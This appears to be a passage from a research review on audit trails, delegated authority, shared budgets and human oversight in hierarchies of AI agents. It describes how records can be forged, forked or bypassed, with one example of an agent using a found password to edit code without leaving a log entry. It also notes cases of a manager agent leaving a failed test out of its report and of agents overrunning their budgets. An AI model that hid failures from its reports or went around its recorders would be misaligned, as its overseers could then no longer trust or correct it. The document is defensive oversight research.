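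In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain alone and then with further layers. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The first layer they added was a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries of a batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry in the batch, and adding the tree exposed all the changes.

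Neither layer detects a *fork*, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so checking one alone doesn't reveal the fork. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore publish the root of every batch on a public blockchain, where the operator can't quietly replace it, so the second version won't match the published root. This protects outsiders even against the operator, except for entries written since the last publication. With batches of 100 entries and one event per second, that gap is 100 seconds. The invented company's 2,400 tool calls would take up about 1.2 megabytes. Publishing their roots would cost less than six cents at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for a cheap secondary network, and 3,000 times as much on the main Ethereum network.

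A chain protects the sequence of entries in one log, but it doesn't show whether the agent named as the parent really gave the order. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) studies this question for agents that belong to different *deployers*, the services that host agents and hold their signing keys. In the simplest design, the child's record contains the hash of the parent's record, and only the child's deployer signs the child's record. As long as all keys stay secret, nobody can remove or swap a record without breaking the chain.

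Suppose the company hires a translation firm to run one line for its manuals, and a thief steals the firm's key. The thief can write a manual, name the company's manager as the parent, compute the hash of the manager's visible record and sign with the stolen key. The record passes every check because the design doesn't require the company to confirm the order. Replacing the hash with a Merkle root would not prevent this forgery.

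Liu and Yu's third design, SIGNED-DAG, requires both deployers to sign the same text. That text contains the hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's record, including a hash of the child's output. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that an item may have several parents.) The thief can't supply the company's signature, so the check fails. Liu and Yu prove that a thief who holds only the child's key would have to forge a signature or break the hash function to pass the check.

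The second signature requires the parent's deployer to be online, and if it refuses or takes too long, the delegation fails. A thief with both keys can forge any link. Delegations between agents of the same deployer need only one signature, and a thief with that deployer's key can rewrite everything after a chosen point. The invented company would therefore gain little from using SIGNED-DAG among its own 64 agents unless it gave its managers separate hosts and keys. The design makes more sense for delegations between the company and the translation firm.

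In a live test with a local language model, thirty tasks took an average of 770.8 milliseconds each without any evidence and 813.1 with both signatures. The version with only the child's signature took longer, at 826.2, even though it does less work, so much of the difference between these averages is probably ordinary variation in the model's response time. The more informative direct measurements were 11.6 milliseconds to produce the record with both signatures and 16.7 to check it, compared with 681.3 for the model alone.

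*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents the Verified Execution Trace, designed for agents that pass a task from one to the next without an orchestrator. Each message names its sender and receiver and contains the task's identifier, the step number, the time and deadline, the permitted agents, the finished and remaining work, and the previous message's hash. The sender signs each message, and the whole series travels with the task. An auditor checks that the receiver named in one message is the sender of the next. Someone who steals an agent's key can therefore claim orders only from agents that had actually sent that agent work.

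Laws and colleagues prove that, if the signatures and hashes are secure, no malicious agent can forge an honest agent's message or change what came before it without being detected. However, an auditor can't always tell which agent is at fault. When an agent rejects a message because the signature fails, either the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, so the auditor has to suspect both. The system also assumes that malicious agents don't work together. It has a version for hierarchies that allows parallel subtasks, but Laws and colleagues evaluated only the sequential version.

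*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a safeguard against missing records rather than forged ones. A gateway outside the model writes an evidence entry before it lets an action run. The entry contains the action, the agent, its permissions, the version of the rules, the decision and the hash of the previous entry. If the gateway can't reach the evidence store, it refuses the action. In Jarmak's example, an agent opened a pull request and crashed before recording it. With this gateway, the crash would leave an entry with no known result, which is easier to follow up than a pull request with no entry. But an entry written in advance can't include the outcome, so the company still needs a second entry afterwards or evidence from the repository.

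Muruaga reports a delay of 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of decisions, but that figure excludes the time for writing to the store, which is the step this design adds. *Auditable Agents* reports a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records. At that rate, a task agent's forty calls would take a third of a second longer in total.

| Design | What a valid record rules out | What can still go wrong | Measured cost |
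|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | changes before the last entry | a changed last entry, a second version of the log | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain text |
| Agent Flight Recorder with published roots (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | changes anywhere in published batches, and second versions | false or missing entries | same median, about 30 milliseconds at the 99th percentile; $2.30 per 100,000 events |
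| Signature by the child only (Liu and Yu) | removed or swapped links, if keys are secret | an invented parent after theft of the child's key | 24.3 microseconds to check the ancestry |
| SIGNED-DAG (Liu and Yu) | an invented parent at another deployer, even after that theft | theft of both keys | 499.2 microseconds to check the ancestry |
| Verified Execution Trace (Laws and colleagues) | forged or rearranged messages of honest agents | malicious agents that cooperate | negligible beside the model's own time |
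| Evidence before execution (Muruaga) | an action through the gateway without an entry | actions outside the gateway, a cut-off end of the log | up to 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of decisions, without storage |

These timings come from different machines and cover different steps, so they can't be used to rank the designs. All are short compared with the time a model takes to respond, which makes speed a weak reason to leave records unprotected.

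Muruaga calls the resulting trail complete, which is true if every action has to pass through the gateway, as Muruaga assumes. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose recorder also intercepts tool calls, expressly don't promise completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. For example, an agent that found a password for the repository could edit the tax code directly, and neither system would record the edit.

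### Full traces or summaries

Besanson's ban on summaries is meant to preserve the record of who made each decision. If a manager replaces a task agent's trace with the statement that the agent decided to change the rounding, a reader can't tell whether the task agent made that decision or carried out one made above it. Besanson argues that this difference determines whether human oversight was effective under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

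*Auditable Agents* describes a similar loss. An agent reads customer records and sends an email with a person's approval, after a policy check blocked an earlier version and the agent changed the text. A summary that mentions only the approved email would be accurate, but an auditor reading it would not know to ask the most important question, which is whether the change was a proper correction or a way around the policy.

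The case for summaries is that full traces are too long for anyone to read. At one minute per tool call, a person would need 40 hours to review the company's tax job and 19 years without a break to review the 10 million calls of Cursor's browser project. Orchestrators have a similar problem. If Lin is right that planners work well because their context stays free of detail, an orchestrator that had to read twenty full traces would lose that advantage.

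A system can follow Besanson's rule and still meet this need, because the rule concerns what the system keeps in the trace tree. The software that runs the agents can store a trace there without showing it to the manager's model, so the manager can still work from a paragraph. Deciding what an auditor or the head of product should read is harder, since they can't read everything either.

One compromise is a short record that points to a full one. The Agent Flight Recorder keeps a small entry for each event, listing its number, time, tool and a hash of the full content, and stores the content separately in encrypted form. An auditor who asks about three events out of a thousand receives the keys to those three, decrypts them and checks each against its hash. The operator can't hand over an altered version, because its hash wouldn't match. But if the content has been lost, the hash proves only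 that it once existed.

Short entries with fixed fields are also easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the check that had evaluated one harmful action, a text search of ordinary logs returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant one. The test shows that fields help, but not how much they would help a real investigator, because the researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, and plain text search is a weak baseline.

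Laws and colleagues made the record readable in a different way. Their auditing system verifies the full signed trace before condensing it to four items per step: the task the agent received, the part it did itself, the result, and the work it passed on. A language model given this version identified the malicious agent in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the type of attack. This is encouraging for summaries that software derives from verified records, but the model was told that exactly one agent was malicious, and a normal task involved only about three steps.

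Neither design deals with the refund error, because the manager's report left out the failed test and so had no sentence about it to which a pointer could be attached. A reader would have to open the traces to find the failure, and nothing in the report would give them a reason to look. It would be better for software to count the failed tests, blocked actions and retries in the trace tree and add the figures to every report, with a pointer to each case. The manager could still describe the work however it liked, but it couldn't hide the failed test. SARC's preserved tree and the Flight Recorder's fields provide most of what this needs, but none of the experiments here tried it on a manager's report.

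Researchers also disagree about what counts as the full record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log agents' reasoning, including how they divided up goals and which plans they rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to store it. Their narrower record is enough to match actions with orders, but it may not be enough to find out why the manager left out the failed test.

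### False records and other companies' records

A signed record can still be false. Liu and Yu's design relies on the deployer's software to sign exactly what the agent released, so if an attacker tricks the agent into writing a harmful text, that text gets a valid signature. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, entries made before an intruder takes over the machine stay reliable, but nobody can trust later ones. The recorder itself can also be at fault, as when Dai and colleagues' harness wrote false entries into an unbroken hash chain. Besanson's checker found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs, but it tests only whether every action has a non-empty call chain, not whether that chain is true.

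Catching a false record therefore requires comparing it with evidence from elsewhere, which is harder when another company holds that evidence. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organizations. In the example, that would be the invoicing company, which controls its own program agent and managers but has no access to the translation firm's logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests deciding in advance which role is responsible for what, so that accountability doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

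Even two willing companies would have trouble matching their records today. Liu and Yu's prototype turns each record into text with sorted fields before hashing it, while the Agent Flight Recorder uses a binary format, so the same event would get a different hash in each. Somebody also has to maintain the list of approved deployers and their keys that SIGNED-DAG needs. If the companies publish roots on a blockchain, they don't need to agree on a neutral record-keeper, but they still have to agree on who stores the full content and when to disclose it. The Verified Execution Trace avoids part of this by sending the whole history along with the task. The translation firm would then receive everything that earlier agents had written about the job, which many companies would refuse to allow.

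Standards work has begun at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Liu and Yu cite a draft architecture, dated May 2026, for auditing delegation between agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite another draft, for a common log format with hash chains and optional signatures. Until companies adopt a shared protocol, the invoicing company and the translation firm would have to agree in their contract on how to match their records.

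## How authority and limits pass down the hierarchy

*Delegated authority* is permission that one person or agent gives another to act on its behalf. *Authority narrowing* is the rule that an agent can pass down no more authority than it holds. For example, the fictional company's head of product can change any of its software, while the agent that fixes the tax rounding needs access to only one folder. Authority narrowing works well for permissions, such as who may edit which file. Rules that depend on information held higher up are harder to pass down, and limits shared by several branches of the hierarchy, such as a budget, need a separate mechanism.

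### Permissions can only shrink

The shared authority recorded in SARC's attribution tuple comes from a simple formula. Besanson numbers the members of a call chain from 0, the original principal, to *k*, the acting agent. The authority at depth *k* is whatever all of them may do:

auth(*k*) = authority(0) ∩ authority(1) ∩ … ∩ authority(*k*)

Adding an agent can't increase authority, because auth(*k*+1) = auth(*k*) ∩ authority(*k*+1), where ∩ means the overlap of two sets. That overlap can't contain anything that auth(*k*) lacks.

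Suppose manager 1 can edit the tax folder, edit the web folder and run tests. Task agent 7's own account can edit the tax folder, run tests and release software. The head of product and the program agent can do all four. When task agent 7 acts on manager 1's orders, it can edit the tax folder and run tests, but it can't release software because manager 1 can't.

Tallam traces this idea to research on *object capabilities*, in which a program holds an unforgeable token for each thing it may use and can derive weaker tokens for other programs but never stronger ones. Narrowing guards against the *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its broad permissions for someone who has fewer. This protection fails if tools don't enforce the narrowed permissions. If the release tool checks only task agent 7's own account, the release goes through, so Besanson requires every tool to apply the authority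 of the whole chain.

Under this formula, the program agent must hold every permission that any agent below it uses, even those it doesn't need itself, because a permission missing at the top drops out of every overlap. An intruder who takes over the program agent therefore gains the widest access of any agent in the company. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an intruder could damage never grows from one agent to the next one down the chain. Muruaga's software gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight handoffs and included 76 cases it was meant to refuse.

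Muruaga also passes down a list of forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending mail outside the company. A lower layer can add to this list or reduce the permissions it passes on, but it cannot remove entries or expand permissions.

Neither proof shows that an agent's authority suits its task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a language model may choose which permissions to pass on, while cryptography only prevents later agents from widening them. If manager 1 gives task agent 7 access to two folders when it needs only one, every check still passes.

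### Rules that a task agent can't check

Agents inherit rules as well as permissions. Without inheritance, a manager agent that isn't allowed to email customers could ask an agent without that ban to do it, which Besanson calls *constraint laundering*. In SARC, the ban passes to the second agent along with the task.

But a task agent may lack the information it needs to follow a rule. Suppose some of the company's customers have contracts that require 30 days' notice before their invoices change, and the head of product tells the program agent to respect those contracts. The program agent and manager 1 have the list of contracts, but task agent 7 has only its instructions and a folder of code, so it can't tell whether an edit would break the rule.

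Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested how a model performs when the deciding fact is missing. Each of 40 tasks contained a log of 60 changes to a shared setting, and the model had to name the current version. When Heng hid the last event, three answers fitted the log equally well. The model got between 12 and 17 tasks right, which is statistically no better than guessing. Longer reasoning, a second agent acting as verifier, and majority voting didn't help. Adding one sentence that named the current version raised the score to 40. In a companion study that Heng reports, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, answered 76 of 80 tasks as if the hidden event had changed nothing. A task agent that can't see the contracts may likewise proceed as if there were none.

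SARC's answer is to check each rule at the deepest layer able to decide it. For a rule set at layer *i* and an action at layer *j*, that is

*j*′ = the largest *k* from *i* to *j* at which an agent can decide the rule.

If the program agent is layer 1, the manager layer 2 and the task agent layer 3, then the contract rule has *j*′ = 2 and the manager checks it. Besanson chooses the deepest qualifying layer because it is closest to the action and so has the most recent information. At least one layer always qualifies, assuming that whoever set the rule could also decide it. That assumption fails for an instruction such as "don't upset important customers", which no program can test at any layer.

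In SARC, an orchestrator that has to check a rule for the agent below it does so before handing out the work if the rule is *hard* (no breach allowed) or calls for a person's decision. It checks *soft* rules, which an agent may break at a stated penalty, after the work comes back. But before handing out the work, manager 1 knows only the task, not which edit task agent 7 will choose. If the agent decides to change the shared invoice template, the manager's earlier check may not have covered it. The manager could send down the missing information, such as a list of off-limits templates, or the agent could ask before every edit. The list takes less work as long as it stays short and doesn't change during the job.

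Checks take time, and a task agent three layers down may inherit a dozen of them. Each rule in SARC therefore comes with a time allowance, and an agent that can't finish the check in that time has to refuse the job. If two rules conflict, the company either ranks them in advance or has the system pass the conflict to a person. Besanson doesn't let the agents negotiate, because nobody could audit the result.

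When several principals have a say, SARC requires all of them to agree by default, as when a purchase needs approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department. A company can declare that any one of them is enough, such as letting any senior clinician authorize an emergency exception, but it must state who qualifies. If no permission is common to everyone in the chain, the work stops. The default can hold up a job because one approver never granted access, but the opposite default would let actions through without full authority.

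### Limits shared by several lines

Suppose the company caps the program's spending at $100,000 a month and gives each of its twelve lines a limit of $10,000. Each limit is far below the cap, so authority narrows correctly on every path from the top. But together the lines can spend $120,000 a month without any of them exceeding its limit.

Narrowing limits an agent relative to the agents above it, whereas a shared cap limits the combined spending of agents side by side. Heng proves that agents who each check only their own spending can't guarantee that they stay within a common budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each pass their own check and spend 6, for a total of 12. More careful checking doesn't help, because neither agent can see the other's spending.

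One remedy is to divide the cap. If each of the twelve lines gets $8,333, their combined spending can't exceed $100,000. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, does this whenever one agent hands work to another. It subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's, so the two can't spend the same money. The library has to reject negative allowances. An earlier version accepted them, so an agent with $100 could give another agent −$50 and end up with $150. Dividing the cap can also leave money unused, since a line that needs $12,000 has to stop at $8,333 even if another line has spent little of its share.

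The other remedy is to let all the lines draw on one balance, but this creates a timing problem. Suppose $8,000 is left. The calculation line reads the balance and decides to spend $6,000. Before it pays, the web line reads the same $8,000 and also decides to spend $6,000. Each purchase alone fits the balance, but together they cost $12,000, which is $4,000 more than is left.

Reserving the money first prevents this. The calculation line requests $6,000 from the program's ledger, which checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The balance falls to $2,000 before the calculation line has spent anything, so the ledger rejects the web line's later request for $6,000. After the purchase, the calculation line reports the actual price and the ledger releases the remainder. If the ledger checked first and subtracted later, two reservations could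 conflict just as the two purchases did.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and reproduced this kind of collision with three agents calling a model at the same time. Each call used 23 units, but an agent couldn't know that beforehand and had to assume 31.

| Arrangement | Limit | Agents allowed to work | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
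| shared balance, no reservation | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| shared balance, reservation first | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs were nearly identical by design, so they show how the collision happens but not how often. The table also shows that caution can block work that would have fit within the limit. With a limit of 60, two agents could have finished using 46 units, but reservation admitted only one and separate shares admitted none.

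Telling agents how much of a shared budget is left works poorly. Heng gave teams of three agents a joint allowance of 20 commands, and the teams exceeded it in all five runs. When the agents were shown a running count, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the software that ran the commands kept the count and refused the twenty-first, every run stopped at exactly 20. Five runs per arrangement is a small sample, but the result fits Heng's proof. The teams included a planner and a verifier, so a manager agent is unlikely to keep a team within budget unless software enforces the limit.

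Money is easier to limit than information because amounts can be added up. One line may read customers' addresses and another their payment dates, and a manager that receives both can work out something that neither line was supposed to reveal. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits this kind of accumulation based on the original task. Muruaga's forbidden combinations prevent some of it if the system admits actions one at a time, but they apply only within one working session, so they don't stop an attack split over two sessions.

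### What reservation costs

An agent has to estimate what a call will cost before it can reserve money for it. Khan's standard estimate is quick but typically sets aside four to six times the actual cost. At that rate, the company's $100,000 could be fully reserved for calls that would cost only $17,000 to $25,000, and other lines would have to wait for money that nobody was going to spend. Asking the model's provider to count the text first brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. For a task agent that makes forty calls, this adds 38 to 70 seconds.

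Reservation also makes every line depend on the layer above. If the program's ledger goes down, all twelve lines have to stop spending or risk breaking the cap. As a compromise, the ledger could advance each manager $25,000 and keep the last $25,000 in reserve. Lines would then reserve from their manager's share, and only a manager that had run out would need the program's ledger. Some money would sit idle, but the program's ledger would receive fewer requests.

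*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, applies each charge to the acting agent and to every agent above it, so one purchase counts against all their limits. Its preliminary check rejects a request that can't fit within the limits, but only a reservation sets the amount aside. Two lines could both pass the check and still overshoot by $4,000. If a call fails and its cost is unclear, the system charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement. This protects the cap but can use it up on work that never happened.

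### SARC's simulation

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing agent. Each run had 1,000 orders, and Besanson repeated it with 50 random seeds (starting values that give each run different orders). A hard rule required approval for orders above €50,000. A soft rule called for purchasing to slow down when spending over the past 24 hours reached €475,000. A third rule required a person to review orders from first-time suppliers. The agent's reward was the total amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break all three rules.

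The simulation compared five regimes. An audit after the fact only recorded violations. An output filter read the agent's text and was assumed to catch a quarter of the large orders. Workflow rules blocked large orders in advance but did not enforce the other two rules. Policy as code, in which a general rule engine evaluates each action, covered large orders and new suppliers. SARC covered all three rules. The figures are averages per run.

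| Regime | Hard violations | Soft overages | New suppliers without review | Escalations | Added delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the fact | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 | 7 ms |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 | 12 ms |
| Policy as code | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 | 21 ms |

On hard violations, SARC did no better than two simpler regimes. Its advantage was in soft overages, which fell 89.5%, from 937.1 to 98.8. Besanson acknowledges that this drop came from a throttle in SARC's rules, which slowed purchasing once the window was full and which the policy-as-code regime lacked. Any system could add the same throttle and should get a similar result. The size of the drop also depends on how tight the limit was. Besanson chose order sizes that average about €10,000, so fewer than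 fifty orders fill the window. Without a throttle, nearly every later order counts as an overage.

SARC's better coverage also produced 26 more escalations per run than policy as code, roughly the number of large orders, and each takes a person's time. The delays are simulation assumptions, not measurements. Besanson warns that the task is synthetic and that an agent with a better-designed reward might break fewer rules under any regime.

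The simulation has only one purchasing agent, which is the more serious limitation for a hierarchy. It tests whether checks in the right place stop bad orders, but it doesn't test how authority narrows, how rules are inherited or how several agents share a budget. Only the formula and the design support those parts of SARC.

The zeros in the table assume perfect checks, so Besanson also ran SARC with faulty ones. When checks missed 1% of violations and enforcement failed 1% of the time, an average of 0.46 hard violations per run got through. With 10% misses and no enforcement failures, the average was 2.52, and with 10% misses and 5% failures it was 3.66. Even the worst case is far below the average of 26.8 with an audit after the fact.

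The remaining violations seem to depend both on errors in the checks and on how many chances the agent has to break a rule, although Besanson concludes that only the errors matter. Ten percent of 26.8 is 2.7, close to the 2.52 in the simulation, so doubling the number of large orders should roughly double the violations that get through. The test couldn't show this because it varied only the error rates. A company that grows from one purchasing line to twelve should expect more violations in total, even if its checks stay equally good.

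### Proving that authority narrowed in a deep chain

Within one system, software can verify that authority never widens as it passes down the chain. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs a token stating what it passes on. To check an action, the system starts from the acting agent's token and works up to the original one. At each step, it confirms that the signature is valid, that the token grants no more than its parent did at the time, and that nobody has withdrawn it. It repeats this process for every action it checks, without reusing earlier results. Explicit rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which others and how deep the chain may go. The depth limit also helps against attackers who try to make a chain too long for anyone to interpret.

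The same check is much harder across companies. Surapani and colleagues regard the principle of narrowing as settled, but consider it an open problem to prove that the principle was followed when agents use different software and describe their authority in ordinary language. For example, the invoicing company's manager may have permission to "edit files in the manuals folder" and ask the translation firm's agent to "bring the German manual into line with the new tax rule". Software can't reliably decide whether that request falls within the permission. The receiving service must also run the check, and cryptography can't guarantee that it does, as *AIP* (2026) notes about its own protocol for delegation between agents.

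Withdrawing authority is the least developed part. Many designs let an agent narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because no clear mechanism carries the withdrawal immediately to every agent further down. *AIP*'s first version has no revocation and relies on tokens that expire within an hour. A fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests also limiting the number of operations. In the tax job, a token valid for forty calls would cover a task agent's normal work and limit the harm if a withdrawal arrived late.

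Withdrawing an order is harder when chains branch and merge. Suppose a terminology agent at the translation firm works for both manager 1 and manager 3, and manager 1 withdraws its order. If the system cancels everything below that order, manager 3 loses the agent too. If the system cancels only agents that the invoicing company hosts, the terminology agent keeps manager 1's authority. *VERA* (2026) proposes cutting off exactly those agents whose every path to the top ran through the withdrawn order. In a replay of 1,960 withdrawals, the usual methods of canceling an agent or a whole branch could not reproduce this result. Under *VERA*'s rule, the terminology agent keeps working for manager 3, but it should have only the permissions that come through manager 3. A tool can enforce that only if it can determine which order each call belongs to.

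## How many agents people can oversee

*Escalation* means passing a decision up to a higher agent or to a person. A hierarchy needs it when no program can check a rule, or when an action is too serious to leave to software. An escalation helps only if the person who receives it has time to understand the case. *Review capacity* is the number of decisions a reviewer can understand, not merely approve, in a given time.

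### Approving and understanding

A person who spends ten seconds on each request can approve 360 an hour, but understanding each request takes longer, even under good conditions. *AgentHop* (2026), a set of test questions about scientific papers, reports how long its human reviewers took to check each item. The median was 88 seconds, and one item in twenty took more than 228, so a reviewer could check about 30 to 40 an hour. The reviewers had a guide to each item, prepared by an AI model, that split the answer into separate claims. Requests from agents rarely come with such a guide, and the times don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

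In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six small functions. The agent wrote two correctly and made errors in two others that caused the supplied tests to fail. The last two each contained a *silent defect*, an error that the tests didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, although the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

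One of these defects resembles the refund error in the hypothetical company. The agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't expose the problem, but a test with one charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 of those the checking was too general to help, such as asking the agent whether its solution was right. In another five, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.

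They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Both figures include time spent instructing the agent, and the longer one probably includes some repair work, so they are only a rough guide to how long a review takes. At 10.8 minutes each, a reviewer gets through five or six tasks an hour. The hypothetical company's 242 tasks in one week would take about 44 hours to review, slightly more than one person's working week. A company of that size could therefore carefully review every task, as long as the tasks are no larger than these exercises.

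Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company can't assume that the people who use agents most are its best reviewers.

### Supervising several agents at once

Those participants dealt with one agent at a time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied developers who run several. They interviewed 14 experienced users in their own research organization, eight of whom usually had three sessions open. The most sessions each developer had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who could send small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

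Long and colleagues then had 16 developers work on six short programming jobs, with and without a tool that helps plan the work, records each session and shows which agents are waiting for an answer. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more jobs per minute. The developers did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The tool helped people keep track of more agents, but this doesn't show that they understood more of the work. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so they can't show how many agents a person could follow over a working day.

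At three agents per person, the hypothetical company would need 20 people to supervise its 60 task agents directly. It uses manager agents to avoid this, but none of these studies tested people who supervise agents through other agents. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study with 17 participants, mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards and reduced the need to watch it in progress. Larger tasks would probably be harder to oversee.

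Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. One agent can therefore write as fast as six to nine people can read. Supervision also competes with the reviewer's other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while they grant permissions, check the agent's accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and anticipate the consequences.

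### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that individual approval loses its meaning when there are too many decisions. They say a person has *authority* over a decision if the organization recognizes them as the one who makes it, and *capacity* if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on and how it could go wrong. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

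The argument compares *G*, the number of decisions per hour that need approval, with *H*, the number a person can understand per hour. The reviewer can study every decision as long as *G* is no larger than *H*. When *G* grows well beyond *H*, the reviewer has too little time to understand each decision and relies on substitutes, such as a green mark next to the test results. The company still records each approval with a name and a time, and the record looks the same as one left by somebody who read the code.

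Romanchuk and Bondar state five conditions for this result:

1. The number of decisions can exceed any fixed human capacity.
2. Each decision needs a formal approval by a person.
3. Nobody has the role of owning a whole batch of decisions.
4. The organization favors speed over depth of review.
5. Authority belongs to single decisions, not to batches or whole systems.

The reading speeds support the claim that agents can outpace people. But *G* counts only decisions that need approval, and the company chooses how many do. Cursor's browser project, for example, ran without any approvals after it started. The hypothetical company could ask the head of product to approve one release instead of 60 edits. That would reduce *G*, but a release takes longer to understand than an edit, so *H* would fall too unless the head of product reviewed it differently.

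Human capacity isn't completely fixed either. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that it grows with the number of reviewers, at most proportionally. A company could keep pace by hiring a reviewer for every few production lines, but it would lose much of the saving from automation. Feedback may also help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their work, although practice may explain part of the gain. If the number of agents keeps growing, even doubling human capacity only postpones the problem.

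There is little direct evidence that organizations favor speed, but the idea fits what 12 regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues in interviews before the experiment. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far.

The argument fails where people own batches or systems. An employee who answers for everything the calculation line produces, for example, needs to understand the line's rules, tests and error rate, but not every edit. Romanchuk and Bondar list such ownership as one of three ways out, along with limiting the number of decisions and letting the system act on its own while treating the results as the organization's liability. But ownership doesn't bring understanding by itself. An owner who never examines the line's work has authority over the batch without the capacity to understand it, so the same vacuum appears one level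 up.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that review breaks down suddenly when *G* exceeds *H* by some factor τ. They didn't measure τ, and they say their argument requires only that it exists. It's easy to accept that there is a limit, since nobody can understand a million decisions an hour, but a company can't learn from this argument whether its own limit is 10 an hour or 100. The breakdown also needn't be sudden. A reviewer with 40 decisions and time for 20 could study half and approve the rest unread, so the vacuum would cover only the unread half.

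Having little work to review doesn't guarantee that people understand it either. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants each had only one agent and decided for themselves when a task was finished, but they still missed most of the silent defects.

The argument is meant for decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, such as releases and payments. It is conceptual, and its examples are schematic, not from a real company. The risk is real, and it makes an approval in an audit trail weak evidence of review, but the argument doesn't establish how often the vacuum occurs.

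### Whether more automated checks reduce understanding

Companies often respond to errors by adding automated tests that run on every proposed change. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can leave reviewers understanding less. Suppose a reviewer has six minutes per change and receives ten test results instead of two. Reading the results takes less effort than reading the code, so the reviewer shifts attention to them. Over time, the team also gets out of the habit of opening the code. Its capacity to review changes then shrinks, even though its size and hours stay the same.

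A check can also verify less than it appears to. In Romanchuk and Bondar's schematic orchestrator, a job counts as finished when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed the result at least twice. Another program then looks for the phrase "tests: pass" in the agent's report. Neither step runs a test, so both rely on the agent's own statements. If the change later causes damage, the reviewer can point to these checks, but nobody in the chain both understood and approved the change.

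No experiment here compared reviewers who had many checks with reviewers who had few. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure may make people suspicious for a short time, and a single success may be enough to end that suspicion. But the 11 cases come from only six people, and on average participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

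Warnings don't reliably hold people's attention either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that their coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code.

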